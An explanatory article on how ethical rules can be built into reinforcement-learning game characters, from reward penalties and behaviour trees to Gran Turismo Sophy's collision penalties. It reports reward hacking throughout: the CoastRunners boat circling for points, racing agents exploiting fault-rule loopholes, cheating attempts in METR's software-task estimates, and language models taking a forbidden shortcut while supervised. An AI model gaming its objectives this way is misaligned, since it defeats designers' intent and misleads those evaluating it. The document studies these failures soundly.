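# Ethical constraints on reinforcement learning agents in games

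## How a game agent learns, and where an ethical rule could enter

Many of the characters in a video game are non-player characters, or NPCs, meaning that a program controls them. A designer can script an NPC, for instance with a behaviour tree, a hand-written tree of conditions and actions that sets what the character does at each moment. A designer can also train an NPC by reinforcement learning. The agent, the program that chooses the character's actions, then plays the game many times, receives a number after each action and gradually learns behaviour that earns a large total.

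A scripted character leaves bystanders alone if someone wrote a branch telling it to, but a trained character has no such branch. How to give it the rule is a problem for machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically. Research combining machine ethics with reinforcement learning is fairly recent. In their systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that the number of such papers had risen steadily since 2020 and peaked in 2023.

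### States, actions and return

Researchers usually describe a game as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the game can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function that gives the agent a number after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, however the game got there. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Training seeks the policy with the largest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

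G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a character has to fetch a coin worth 10 points, and nothing else in the game earns points. A corridor leads to the coin in two moves, but the character must knock down a villager to get through. A detour takes five moves and disturbs nobody. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the corridor gives a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the detour gives 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56, so discounting makes the quicker route worth more.

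The agent starts without these figures. Q-learning, one of the simplest training methods, estimates them by trial and error. It keeps a table with a cell for every pair of a state s and an action a. The number in the cell, the Q-value, is the current estimate of the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each move corrects one cell:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

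Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, "max" picks the highest Q-value among the actions available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the cell for "push through" at the mouth of the corridor holds 4, α is 0.5, and the agent pushes through. The push gives a reward of 0, but the coin is now one move away, and the best Q-value in the new state is already 10. The new estimate is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is 5 more than the old one, and the cell rises by half the difference, to 6.5. Another push takes it to 7.75, and with repetition it approaches 9. The cell for the detour climbs towards 6.56 in the same way. During training the agent also picks some actions at random, because it can't improve its estimate for an action it never tries. After training it takes the action with the highest value, so it pushes through and knocks the villager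 down.

A table becomes impractical in a game with as many states as chess, so deep Q-learning replaces it with a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its output towards the same target as before, and similar states come to have similar values even if the agent has not visited each one. Actor-critic methods, a common alternative, train one network to produce action probabilities and another to estimate values.

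### Why an omitted rule carries no weight

The villager's fall does not affect this calculation. Only the reward r in the update carries the designer's preferences about conduct, and the push earned 0, the same as any harmless step, so it was neither penalized nor rewarded. If the detour had been shorter, the agent would have left him standing, and an observer counting violations would have found none.

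Standard advice on rewards makes it easy to leave ethical rules out. In the slides that accompany *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto recommend that a goal specify what the agent should achieve and not how, but ethical rules very often concern how a goal is achieved. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) adds that designers build objectives to reward a given goal, and that even a designer who cares about ethics will struggle to list every plausible concern in advance.

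The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, although most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

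As DeepMind (2020) explains, the points for targets changed the optimal policy, so circling was the right solution to the problem the agent had. This was therefore not a failure of learning. Extra rewards along the way can have this effect unless they are "potential-based", which means roughly that the agent gains them by moving towards the goal and loses them by moving back. The collisions are closer to an ethical matter than the missed finish line. The targets in the lagoon more than made up for any time or position the agent lost in them.

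Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way that the designer did not intend. A reward that only resembles the designer's aim does little to prevent this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. An agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. If the agent is limited to deterministic policies, unhackable pairs always exist in which the rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant.

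The problem has persisted since the agents of 2016. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts at cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

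The same thing happens in small games, where conditions are easier to control. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, games in which the agent receives a visible reward while the researchers keep a hidden score for what they want. In one game, the agent loses points for taking a hazardous shortcut only while a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

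The miniature boat race is weaker evidence of hacking than it looks. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile instead of completing laps, which resembles the CoastRunners agent's behavior in the lagoon. But it collected only 9.43 visible points, while another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps and collected 24.07. GPT-5-mini had found a poor strategy, whereas the CoastRunners agent outscored people who raced honestly. The prompts also left out the purpose of the game. Telling a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, so some of the apparent hacking came from missing information.

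An agent can also behave well by accident. In a game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden score of 41.27 because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

### What "ethical" covers

"Ethical" has several meanings in this research. In a racing game it can mean sportsmanship, such as not ramming an opponent off the track. It can mean sparing other characters, as in "vegan" Pac-Man, where the experimenters declare eating the ghosts wrong although the game awards points for it. It can mean fairness, which has its own literature. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) surveys the competing definitions for single agents and for groups. It can also mean obedience to a norm, which is an explicit statement of what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, whatever its moral content. Most of the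 papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed do not specify who decides right from wrong, and the reviewers ask researchers to report their ethical assumptions openly.

Some experiments have no moral content and use a neutral stand-in, such as a forbidden area of a grid or a kind of terrain that the agent should avoid. Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard in many such cases to see what made the example ethical and not just a matter of safety or preference. One experiment, for instance, taught an agent playing Tetris to take account of people's preferences about where colours were placed. The objection is fair, but it matters less when the aim is to test whether a method keeps an agent out of a forbidden area than when the aim is to test whether anyone can say what the agent should avoid.

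That second task is often harder. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) discuss Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human being. They point out that nobody has a general definition of harm for an open-ended robot, because harm means different things in different environments. This is less of a problem in games. The Pac-Man program, for example, already registers when Pac-Man eats a ghost, so a labelling function, which identifies the facts that hold in a game state, can read this directly. A text-based game has no such record of an insult or a betrayal.

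### Four places for a rule

A designer who wants to keep the agent from harming the villager can put the rule in the reward, a constraint on training, a check when the agent acts, or a learned model that evaluates the agent's behavior.

A rule in the reward is a penalty subtracted for each villager the agent knocks down. With a penalty of 1, the agent still pushes through the corridor, because that route is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the detour only 6.56. With a penalty of 3, the corridor is worth 6, so the agent takes the detour. The penalty must exceed about 2.44 to change the agent's route, but this threshold depends on the value of the coin. If the coin is worth 20, the difference in value between the routes doubles and a penalty of 3 is too small. Multi-objective reinforcement learning addresses part of this difficulty by keeping one reward for points and another for conduct. The designer sets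 the trade-off between them separately. With either method, the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it, so it knocks down some villagers during training.

A constraint leaves the game's reward unchanged and adds a limit, such as one villager death per hundred games. Training then has to find the highest return possible without exceeding that limit.

A check at the moment of action can work on an agent that has finished training. Before each move, a separate program looks at the available actions and removes "push through". The cell for that action still holds 9, but the agent has to take the best remaining action, the detour. A gentler version, policy shaping, lowers an action's score or probability without removing it. The designer can read and change the rule without retraining the agent. This approach can fail when every available move breaks some rule. Tennant and colleagues recall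 an Asimov story in which a robot caught between two laws stops moving and endangers its human colleagues, and they cite experiments in which real robots with ethical rules reached a similar deadlock.

A learned judge is a model that infers which moves are wrong from examples, demonstrations or people's verdicts, without a written rule. Its output still has to act through one of the other routes, for example as a penalty or as a reason to block a move. Clark and Amodei suggested similar methods for the boat, reasoning that most people would try to finish the course, so an agent that imitated them would too, and that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also warned that a neural network used as a reward can give high reward to behavior that serves no reasonable goal. An agent can then exploit errors in the judge instead of flaws in the game's score.

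Tennant and colleagues place these options on a continuum from rules that people write from the top down to morality that a system learns from the bottom up. Written rules are easy to oversee but can contradict one another and miss preferences that nobody thought to formalise, while learned morality adapts to new situations but comes without guarantees. Tennant and colleagues favour hybrids that combine an explicit principle with a learning mechanism. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise the two usual ways of encoding ethics, as constraints on behaviour and as a single reward number, and argue for an approach built on virtues. Vishwanath and colleagues list only four papers under virtue ethics and attribute the shortage to the difficulty of putting virtues into code.

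### How the research is distributed

Vishwanath and colleagues searched seven databases, got 605 hits, and narrowed these to 62 papers and then to 48, all from before 4 January 2024. The reward was by far the most common place to intervene. In their tables, which list some papers more than once, 22 papers changed the reward function, 8 the policy, 3 the value function, 2 the training objective and 4 something else, such as the set of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning was used in 14 papers, multi-objective methods in 13, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, in 7. Only 3 used constrained or safe reinforcement learning.

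The reviewers conclude that suitable constrained, multi-objective and safe methods can already produce much ethical behaviour, and that researchers should treat this as established and concentrate on how to represent ethics in the objectives and limits. It seems a little early to treat it as established for constrained training, since only three papers support it.

The test environments are mostly small. In the largest named group, with 10 papers, an agent moves through a space where its goal conflicts with a value. Two of these papers use vegan Pac-Man, and four, all from one team, use a "public civility game" in which rubbish blocks an agent's way and the agent should carry it to a bin instead of throwing it at others. Seven papers test whether agents share resources equitably, for example in foraging games where agents can share or steal and success means the community can support all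 its members. Six use forbidden or preferred states, two use fairly sophisticated simulations (a smart electricity grid and a financial market), and ten fit no group.

Very few teams test their agents in the same environment as another team. Teams generally compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethical constraints, and seldom with a rival method. A method that cuts violations by 90 percent in one game may therefore be better or worse than one that cuts them by half in another.

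## Behaviour trees, and what changes when parts of them are learned

Most studios script their characters with behaviour trees, so these are the natural baseline for the learned methods. *Controlled Design of Human-Like Agents with Context-Guided Learning* (Gotojuch, 2025), a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, traces their first documented use to the early Halo games and calls them the de facto standard for character behaviour. Behaviour trees displaced finite state machines, in which a designer lists the states a character can be in and draws every transition between them. *QL-BT* (Dey and Child, 2013) explains that the number of transitions can become unmanageable as the designer adds states.

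### How a tree selects an action

The game evaluates the tree at regular intervals, and each evaluation is called a "tick". A tick starts at the root and passes from parent to child. Every node it reaches returns success, failure or "running", which means the node needs more time.

A condition node tests a fact about the game, such as whether the character's health is low. An action node makes the character do something. Sequence and selector nodes control the order in which their child nodes run. A sequence tries its children from left to right and stops at the first failure, so it succeeds only if all of them succeed. A selector also works from left to right but stops at the first child that succeeds or is still running, so children further to the left have priority. Dey and Child give the example of fleeing from a grenade, which should go to the left of talking to a team-mate. Designers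 can also attach an inverter to a node to swap its success and failure results.

As an illustration, take a guard who fights intruders but must not strike anyone who has surrendered. For a single intruder, the tree could look like this, with the leftmost child at the top:

- Selector: choose what to do
  - Sequence: arrest
    - Condition: the intruder has surrendered
    - Action: escort the intruder to the cells
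  - Sequence: fight
    - Condition: the intruder is within reach
    - Condition, inverted: the intruder has surrendered
    - Action: strike
  - Action: patrol

Suppose the intruder comes within reach with a drawn sword. The selector tries "arrest", where the surrender condition fails, so the sequence fails and the selector moves on to "fight". There the reach condition succeeds. The surrender condition fails again, but the inverter turns this into success, and the strike begins. The strike returns "running", so the selector stops and the tick doesn't reach "patrol".

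Now the intruder drops the sword, and the game records a surrender. The next tick starts from the root. The surrender condition succeeds, so the guard starts the escort and the tick doesn't reach "fight". A guard in mid-swing also switches to the escort at this tick, but the blow can still land if it connects before then.

The inverted condition is needed even though "arrest" already deals with prisoners, because "arrest" can fail. If a fallen beam blocks the way to the cells, for example, the escort action fails, "arrest" fails with it, and the selector moves on to "fight". The inverted condition then stops the guard from striking the prisoner, and the guard goes on patrol instead, which looks odd but is harmless.

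### What the tree guarantees

Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, set out a formal way to check such a claim. They define a node's influence region as the part of the state space in which the node can affect what the tree does. For the root this is every state. A node with no neighbour to its left has the same region as its parent. Under a sequence, each later child's region contains the states in its left neighbour's region in which that neighbour succeeds, and under a selector those in which it fails. For the guard's strike, this gives:

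strike region = (arrest fails) ∩ (intruder within reach) ∩ (intruder has not surrendered)

This set contains no state in which the intruder has surrendered, so the strike can't run in such a state. That would be true however the strike worked, even if a neural network controlled the sword.

The guard reliably spares someone who surrenders only if the tree's surrender condition is right. If the game records a surrender only when a weapon falls, the condition won't cover an unarmed intruder who kneels. The tree also doesn't protect people the designer forgot, such as a servant standing behind the intruder. If a colleague later gives the guard a crossbow, the new branch must also include the surrender check. Three kinds of attack and four kinds of protected people can require twelve checks, unless the designer puts all the attacks under one shared set of conditions.

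### The same rule as a penalty

A learning guard could have this reward function instead:

r = 10 × (intruder stopped) − 20 × (blow lands on someone who has surrendered)

"Stopped" means unconscious or in a cell, and each bracket is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. After training, the rule's effects are spread over the weights of a network that also controls walking, chasing and fighting, so a designer can't read the rule or edit it on its own. If the studio decides that guards should also show mercy to fleeing intruders, a designer can add a condition to the behaviour tree, but the learning guard needs another penalty and more training, which may also change behaviour that everyone was happy with.

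The guarantee is also lost, because the guard weighs the penalty against other rewards. Suppose fog keeps the guard from seeing whether the intruder's hands are up, and striking is worth 4 points more than waiting, before any penalty. If the penalty for striking an intruder who has surrendered is 20 points and the probability of a surrender is p, the expected penalty is 20p, so striking has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.2. A scripted guard can't see through the fog either, but its designer decides whether "can't tell" counts as a surrender.

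The penalty can also have an unintended effect. Walking a prisoner to the cells takes many moves, so its discounted reward is smaller than that of an immediate knockout. Since the penalty applies only after a surrender, the best policy may be to strike before the intruder can give up. The scripted guard also strikes armed intruders, but no training has optimised its timing.

In return, the learning guard can cope with situations that nobody scripted. When the beam blocks the corridor, the trained guard may take the prisoner another way, because that route also earns 10 points. Restraint learned in the courtyard may or may not carry over to a staircase that never came up in training, and the only way to find out is to test it.

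### What game developers say about control

The loss of control also matters to game developers for reasons unrelated to ethics. For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 professionals who create game characters: seven at large-budget studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. The Microsoft researchers found them through snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants. The researchers held open-ended conversations about workflows and difficulties, transcribed more than 21 hours of recordings, labelled each passage that described a challenge, and grouped the labels into themes.

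Seven participants stressed the designer's control over characters. One designer who worked with behaviour trees complained that studio policy put much of the logic into blocks of code underneath the tree. The designer could do little alone except reorder the blocks, and had to ask an engineer to write a new one or expose its settings. The logic inside these blocks, the tree's leaves, isn't visible in the tree itself. If an engineer puts the surrender check inside the code for "strike", for example, the designer can't see it any more than in a neural network, although the engineer still can.

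Authored behaviour also failed in scenes its authors had not planned for. One engineer described a large boss monster that stood still on a map built for small creatures because it could not reach the player. The team fixed this by adding special scripting to lure the player out of hiding.

Reinforcement learning made the work slower and the results less predictable. All the engineers who used it mentioned how much play an agent needs before it shows even early results. One recalled an agent that collected five samples a second, so an experiment took a couple of weeks to teach it anything. A designer said each round of changes took days rather than hours. Three participants found it hard to predict an agent's behaviour from training graphs, and suspiciously high returns could mean reward hacking, so they had to play against the agent or watch recordings of it. A rare violation, such as hitting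 an intruder who has surrendered, would be easy to miss that way.

The seventeen interviewees were recruited through one another, so they can't represent the industry as a whole. The lab researchers were also building demonstrations rather than finished products. The interviews were about workflow rather than ethics, but one participant warned from experience that agents that imitate people without guardrails can pick up toxic behaviour.

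*Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021) responds to the complaints about control and workflow. It argues that designers need to specify both an agent's goal and how the agent reaches it, and that a single formula is a poor way to specify the latter. An engineer first trains the agent on its task. The designer then watches short clips and picks those that show more of the desired style. The system turns these choices into a "style reward" and continues training the existing agent instead of starting again. A designer could use this method to teach the guard mercy without writing a formula. But each choice conveys only one bit of information, and clips in which nobody surrenders would teach the guard nothing about surrender.

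The style reward still needs a weight, which spoils the agent's performance if it is too high and has no visible effect if it is too low. Aytemiz and colleagues therefore let the designer set a minimum task reward, and a scheduler makes the style reward as large as that minimum permits. Their example is a racing car that must finish within 30 seconds while driving as recklessly as possible.

An ethical rule needs the opposite order of priority. The guard would spare prisoners only to the extent that this didn't interfere with catching intruders, whereas the Ubisoft navigation agents described in a later section have limits on the unwanted conduct itself. Aytemiz and colleagues also use potential-based shaping to protect performance on the task, but this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't enforce an ethical rule by itself. They tried their ideas on a simplified two-dimensional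 navigation task and report no measurements, so the paper is stronger evidence of what designers want than of whether the methods work.

Industry practice has changed less since 2020 than progress in reinforcement learning might suggest. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) finds that most of the industry still relies on handcrafted, predictable behaviour. The reasons it gives include cost and the difficulty of moving a system built for one game to another. Gotojuch counts only a handful of commercial games in 30 years whose characters used learning during play. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the games company Electronic Arts, presents games in which learning supplements hand-written behaviour, but describes current research as too limited for broad deployment across genres.

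*Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (Liu, Cann and colleagues, 2025) also describes adoption as slow. It cites a "recent study" for the claim that characters based on trees remain more viable than learned ones, but that study is the 2021 paper by Aytemiz and colleagues, so the citation adds no independent evidence about 2025. The Electronic Arts paper is better evidence because it comes from a company that has been trying to use the technique.

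### Learned actions under authored conditions

Developers can build a hybrid that keeps the behaviour tree and trains some of its parts, rather than replacing the whole tree with a network. None of the hybrids described here included an ethical rule, but their designs determine whether a surrender check could survive training and what it would protect.

Liu and colleagues built theirs with Schola, a plugin from the chip maker AMD for training agents in the Unreal game engine. Their environment is a shooting game inspired by the human enemies in The Last of Us. Two characters each start with 100 health points and ten rounds of ammunition. Each hit removes 10 health points, and each character tries to reduce the other's health to zero. The authored tree checks the distance to the opponent, whether the two can see each other, whether the character has been badly hurt and how much ammunition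 is left. It then passes control to one of five small networks, one each for fleeing, searching, fighting, hiding and collecting ammunition.

Each network trained separately on a simple reward. The combat network received 0.1 for a hit and 1 for a kill, and lost 0.001 at every step. The hiding network received 0.001 for each step out of sight and lost 1 if the player saw the agent. Training all five took 30 million steps.

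Liu and colleagues compared the hybrid with a fully scripted version of the same tree and with a single network that learned the whole game in five stages over 40 million steps. Without the stages, a single network achieved next to nothing. All three characters always beat an opponent that stood still. The harder opponent never fled or hid and had advantages such as unlimited ammunition:

| Character | Win rate | Average length of match (steps) | Frames per second with ten characters |
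|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tree | 0.59 | 1,840 | 156 |
| Hybrid | 0.53 | 3,969 | 101 |
| Single network | 0.41 | 3,837 | 116 |

The scripted tree won most often, finished fastest and used the least computing time, though Liu and colleagues left out optimisations that would speed up the networks. They don't report the number of matches, so it is hard to judge whether the gap between 0.59 and 0.53 is meaningful. They interpret the wider spread of match lengths as a sign of more varied play, but a character that dithers would produce the same spread.

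The way the tree divides actions among its networks is more useful for ethics than the win rates. Of the five networks, only the combat network has a shooting action. A designer could put a surrender check in front of it and be certain that the character never opens fire while the check registers a surrender. One check in a tree could not guarantee this for the single network, which can shoot at any time. However, once the combat network is running, the tree does not control where it shoots. The reward counted only hits on the player, so training did not penalise the network for hitting a bystander in the line of fire.

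### Learned decisions with an authored fallback

The Schola tree keeps the choice between skills in authored code. Gotojuch trained networks to make some of the choices in the commercial game 60 Seconds!, where the player has a minute to gather items from a house and get out. One network chose whether to explore, collect, deposit, evacuate or wait. Another chose which item to collect. Authored code carried out the decisions.

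The design builds on *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018), which shows how a designer can add an unreliable learned component to a tree and keep the tree's guarantees of safety and of reaching its goal. In Gotojuch's version, each network has its own small subtree. An authored condition first checks whether the subtree may run. Another checks practical requirements, such as whether the player's computer is fast enough. If this second check fails, or if the network fails to execute, an authored fallback takes over.

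The learned parts made the character worse. Over 1,000 games per version, the fully scripted character escaped in time in 57 percent of games, but with both networks in place it escaped in only 12 to 15 percent. The network that chose what to do next caused most of the drop. When Gotojuch replaced it with its scripted fallback and kept the better item-choosing network, the character escaped in 51 percent of games. Even that network collected less than the scripted rule, which picked at random among the items in view. On five new levels, the version with only the item-choosing network escaped in 59 percent of games, and human players escaped in 89 percent.

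These results are weak evidence against learning itself, because the training software crashed on large amounts of demonstration data. Gotojuch could therefore use only part of the recordings of skilled players and had to drop one of the planned algorithms. The results do show the limits of the fallback. It was available throughout but didn't help the character, because it runs only when the network fails to execute, not when the network promptly returns a bad decision. An authored condition in front of the network would protect prisoners in the same way as in the guard's tree. The fallback would protect them only if the designer also wrote a test for decisions that harm them.

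### When training rewrites the conditions

Dey and Child took the opposite approach in 2013 and used learning to replace the conditions. In their simulation, 100 prey animals tried to survive among 20 predators. A designer's tree gave the prey eight actions, with retreat as the highest priority, then idle behaviour such as grazing, and attack last, because the prey were meant to be peaceful. Q-learning ran for a million iterations on a simplified state consisting of each animal's health, its number of neighbours, and its distance from food, a safe haven and the nearest predator.

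The algorithm then rebuilt the tree. It replaced the designer's condition for each action with a list of the half of the recorded states that had the highest Q-values for that action. Conditions that had tested whether an action was possible now tested whether it was worthwhile. The algorithm also sorted the branches by their highest Q-value, which moved attack above idling.

Over 100 runs, the rebuilt tree did slightly better than the designer's tree at keeping prey alive (86.5 against 84.4 on average) and much better at getting them into a haven (47 against 27.4). But prey with the rebuilt tree also killed about one of the 20 predators per run, while prey with the designer's tree killed none. Prey that used the Q-values directly, without any tree, killed about 19. The reward function gave small bonuses for attacking in some situations and none for leaving predators alive.

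Dey and Child describe the few remaining attacks as altruism in defence of other prey. That description seems generous, since the reward table included a reward for prey that assisted one another, but the tree clearly prevented most of the aggression.

This method would remove the guard's surrender check along with the other conditions. The list that replaced it would contain states in which striking had led to high reward. If the simplified description of the game left out surrender, the list couldn't reflect it. If the description included surrender, only a penalty in the reward could keep states involving surrender off the list, and the designer would again have to work out how large the penalty should be. The lists would still be readable, though, and Dey and Child intended the new tree as a set of suggestions, so a designer could review the lists and put the check back.

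### When a learned action changes the facts

Leaving the conditions unchanged is not always enough. Rietz and colleagues trained a simulated warehouse robot to fetch and deliver items while a forklift drives around. An authored condition, "safe from forklift", is checked before any learned controller runs, and the robot makes an emergency stop if the condition fails. Separate controllers learn to move, grasp and place. If each is trained only on its own reward, one can undo the work of another. For example, the "place" controller might drop an item in the wrong spot, so "grasp" has to pick it up again.

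Their remedy starts from the intended order of the steps. For each controller, the tree defines a set of states in which no completed step has come undone. A learned estimate then identifies the actions that would lead out of this set, and the program removes them. For a state x and an action u, the estimate is:

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min[l(x), max Q(x′, u′)]

Here l(x) is positive only if x lies in the permitted set, and the rest of the notation follows the Q-learning update. Ordinary Q-learning adds rewards up, so a large gain can outweigh a penalty. This formula takes a minimum instead, so one forbidden state ahead lowers the value however good the rest of the route is. Rietz and colleagues report better performance, faster learning and fewer constraint violations than with earlier ways of training controllers inside behaviour trees. But the estimate is learned, so its mistakes leave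 gaps that an authored condition wouldn't have.

The guard's tree has the same weakness as the warehouse robot's. Suppose the game cancels a surrender when the prisoner struggles, and a learned controller rewarded for ending the encounter quickly now runs the escort. Training might then produce a guard who handles prisoners so roughly that they struggle. The surrender condition would fail, and the tree, working exactly as written, would allow the guard to strike. The designer could prevent this by treating surrender as a completed step, so that the program removes escort actions likely to undo it.

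## Penalties for unsporting driving in Gran Turismo Sophy

The surrender check in the guard's tree works because the game records a surrender as a fact, but a game can't so simply record whether a racing driver has broken the rules of conduct. Drivers accept a little accidental contact, and whether a collision deserves a penalty depends on who caused it and what it did to the cars involved. Human judges called stewards review each incident and decide. When they penalise a driver in Gran Turismo, the game slows that driver's car to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track.

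Sony AI, a Sony research company, trained an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy to race under these rules in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation 4 driving simulator from Polyphony Digital. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent. Sophy uses an actor-critic method and sets its steering and its throttle or brake ten times a second. It receives a map of the track, the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and a signal when it touches one of them. The signal doesn't indicate whether the contact deserved a penalty.

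### The terms of the reward

Sophy's reward is a weighted sum of the terms below, and the team tuned the weights by hand. A prime marks the value after the agent's latest step, as in the Q-learning update.

| Term | Value at each step, before weighting | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | l′ − l | l: metres travelled along the track's centre line |
| Off-course penalty | −(o′ − o)k², or −(o′ − o)k at Sarthe | o: total time off the course; k: new speed in km/h |
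| Wall penalty | −(w′ − w)k² | w: total time touching a wall |
| Tyre-slip penalty | −Σ min(ρ, 1)θ, over the four tyres | ρ: size of the slip ratio; θ: size of the slip angle |
| Passing bonus | Σ (d − d′), over nearby opponents | d: distance to the opponent, negative if it is behind |
| Any-collision penalty | −1 if the car touches an opponent | |
| Rear-end penalty | −Σ ‖v − vᵢ‖², over opponents ahead that the car touches | v, vᵢ: velocities of the agent and the opponent |
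| Unsporting-collision penalty | −1 if the collision fits a list of bad types | |

The team trained Sophy for three tracks: Dragon Trail Seaside, Lago Maggiore and the Circuit de la Sarthe. Only the reward for Sarthe included the unsporting-collision penalty. Cars there exceed 300 km/h, so the off-course penalty used plain speed to keep its values from growing too large. The Sarthe reward also left out tyre slip.

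The agent receives no progress reward while the car is off the course, which makes cutting corners less attractive. The off-course penalty discourages it further, and the team doubled this penalty in the first and last chicanes at Sarthe, where cutting is easiest. In solo laps at Maggiore, averaged over five training runs, removing the off-course penalty reduced the share of laps within the boundaries from 98 to 90 percent. The car was also slower without the penalty, averaging 115.07 seconds a lap instead of 114.47.

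An earlier Gran Turismo agent shows why some penalties grow with speed. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a fixed penalty for touching a wall either had no effect or, when it was stronger, led the agent to brake and stand still. The researchers replaced it with a penalty proportional to the car's kinetic energy, which penalized crashes much more than light brushes with the wall.

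The passing bonus was added because an agent rewarded only for progress learned to follow a fast opponent and collect points without risking a collision. With the bonus, an agent earns points for every metre it gains on an opponent up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, and loses the same amount for every metre it loses. It therefore can't build up points by repeatedly dropping back and passing again, as the CoastRunners boat did by circling its lagoon. But the bonus also rewards shoving an opponent aside, unless the collision penalties outweigh it.

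The any-collision penalty applies regardless of fault. The rear-end penalty applies only when the agent hits a car ahead of it. It scales with the square of the difference in velocity, so a collision at a closing speed of 10 metres per second incurs 25 times the penalty of one at 2. The unsporting-collision penalty applies on a straight when the agent hits a car from behind or swipes it from the side. In a curve it applies to any collision except one in which an opponent hits the agent from behind.

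### Who is to blame for a collision

The team began with only the simplest of these penalties, which applied to every collision. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early tests against some of Polyphony's best drivers, in which agents trained this way were sometimes too cautious. They braked around opponents and gave way when one approached. Because the penalty applied even when the other driver was at fault, the safest policy was to keep away from everyone, which a human opponent could have exploited. To show the effect clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.

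The team tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to predict which car was to blame, but had too few labelled collisions for it to learn from. Instead, they wrote rules for fault by hand, using those few examples and conversations with stewards. Every version left loopholes, and the agents learned to hit opponents without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues similarly report that as the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

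About a week before Sophy's first public races in July 2021, agents in an internal test pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. Polyphony's drivers warned that the stewards would disqualify such agents. Sony AI writes in its 2026 retrospective, *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On*, that the agents crashed into people "on purpose". The 2022 account supports a narrower description, that none of the reward terms rewarded contact itself, but some contact gained places and escaped the penalties.

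In the remaining week the team combined the two approaches, keeping a small penalty for any collision and adding larger ones for the clearest cases of bad driving. Some invented numbers show why this can work. Suppose a completed pass is worth 20 points. A careful attempt succeeds half the time and leads to contact one time in ten, usually because the other driver turns in. Squeezing the opponent towards the edge of the track always succeeds and always causes contact, but the hand-written fault rule does not count the squeeze as a foul.

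| Penalties | Careful attempt | Squeeze | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for any contact | 10 − 20 = −10 | 20 − 200 = −180 | Stay behind (0) |
| 200 for recognised fouls only | 10 | 20 | Squeeze |
| 30 for any contact, 200 more for recognised fouls | 10 − 3 = 7 | 20 − 30 = −10 | Careful attempt |

The small penalty covers fouls that the fault rule misses, but is small enough that the agent can still race near other cars. The right penalty depends on the size of the prize, as it did with the villager and the coin. If a pass were worth 60 points, the squeeze would again be the best choice. The team found its weights by trial and error, whereas the method in the next section calculates how much weight an ethical reward needs.

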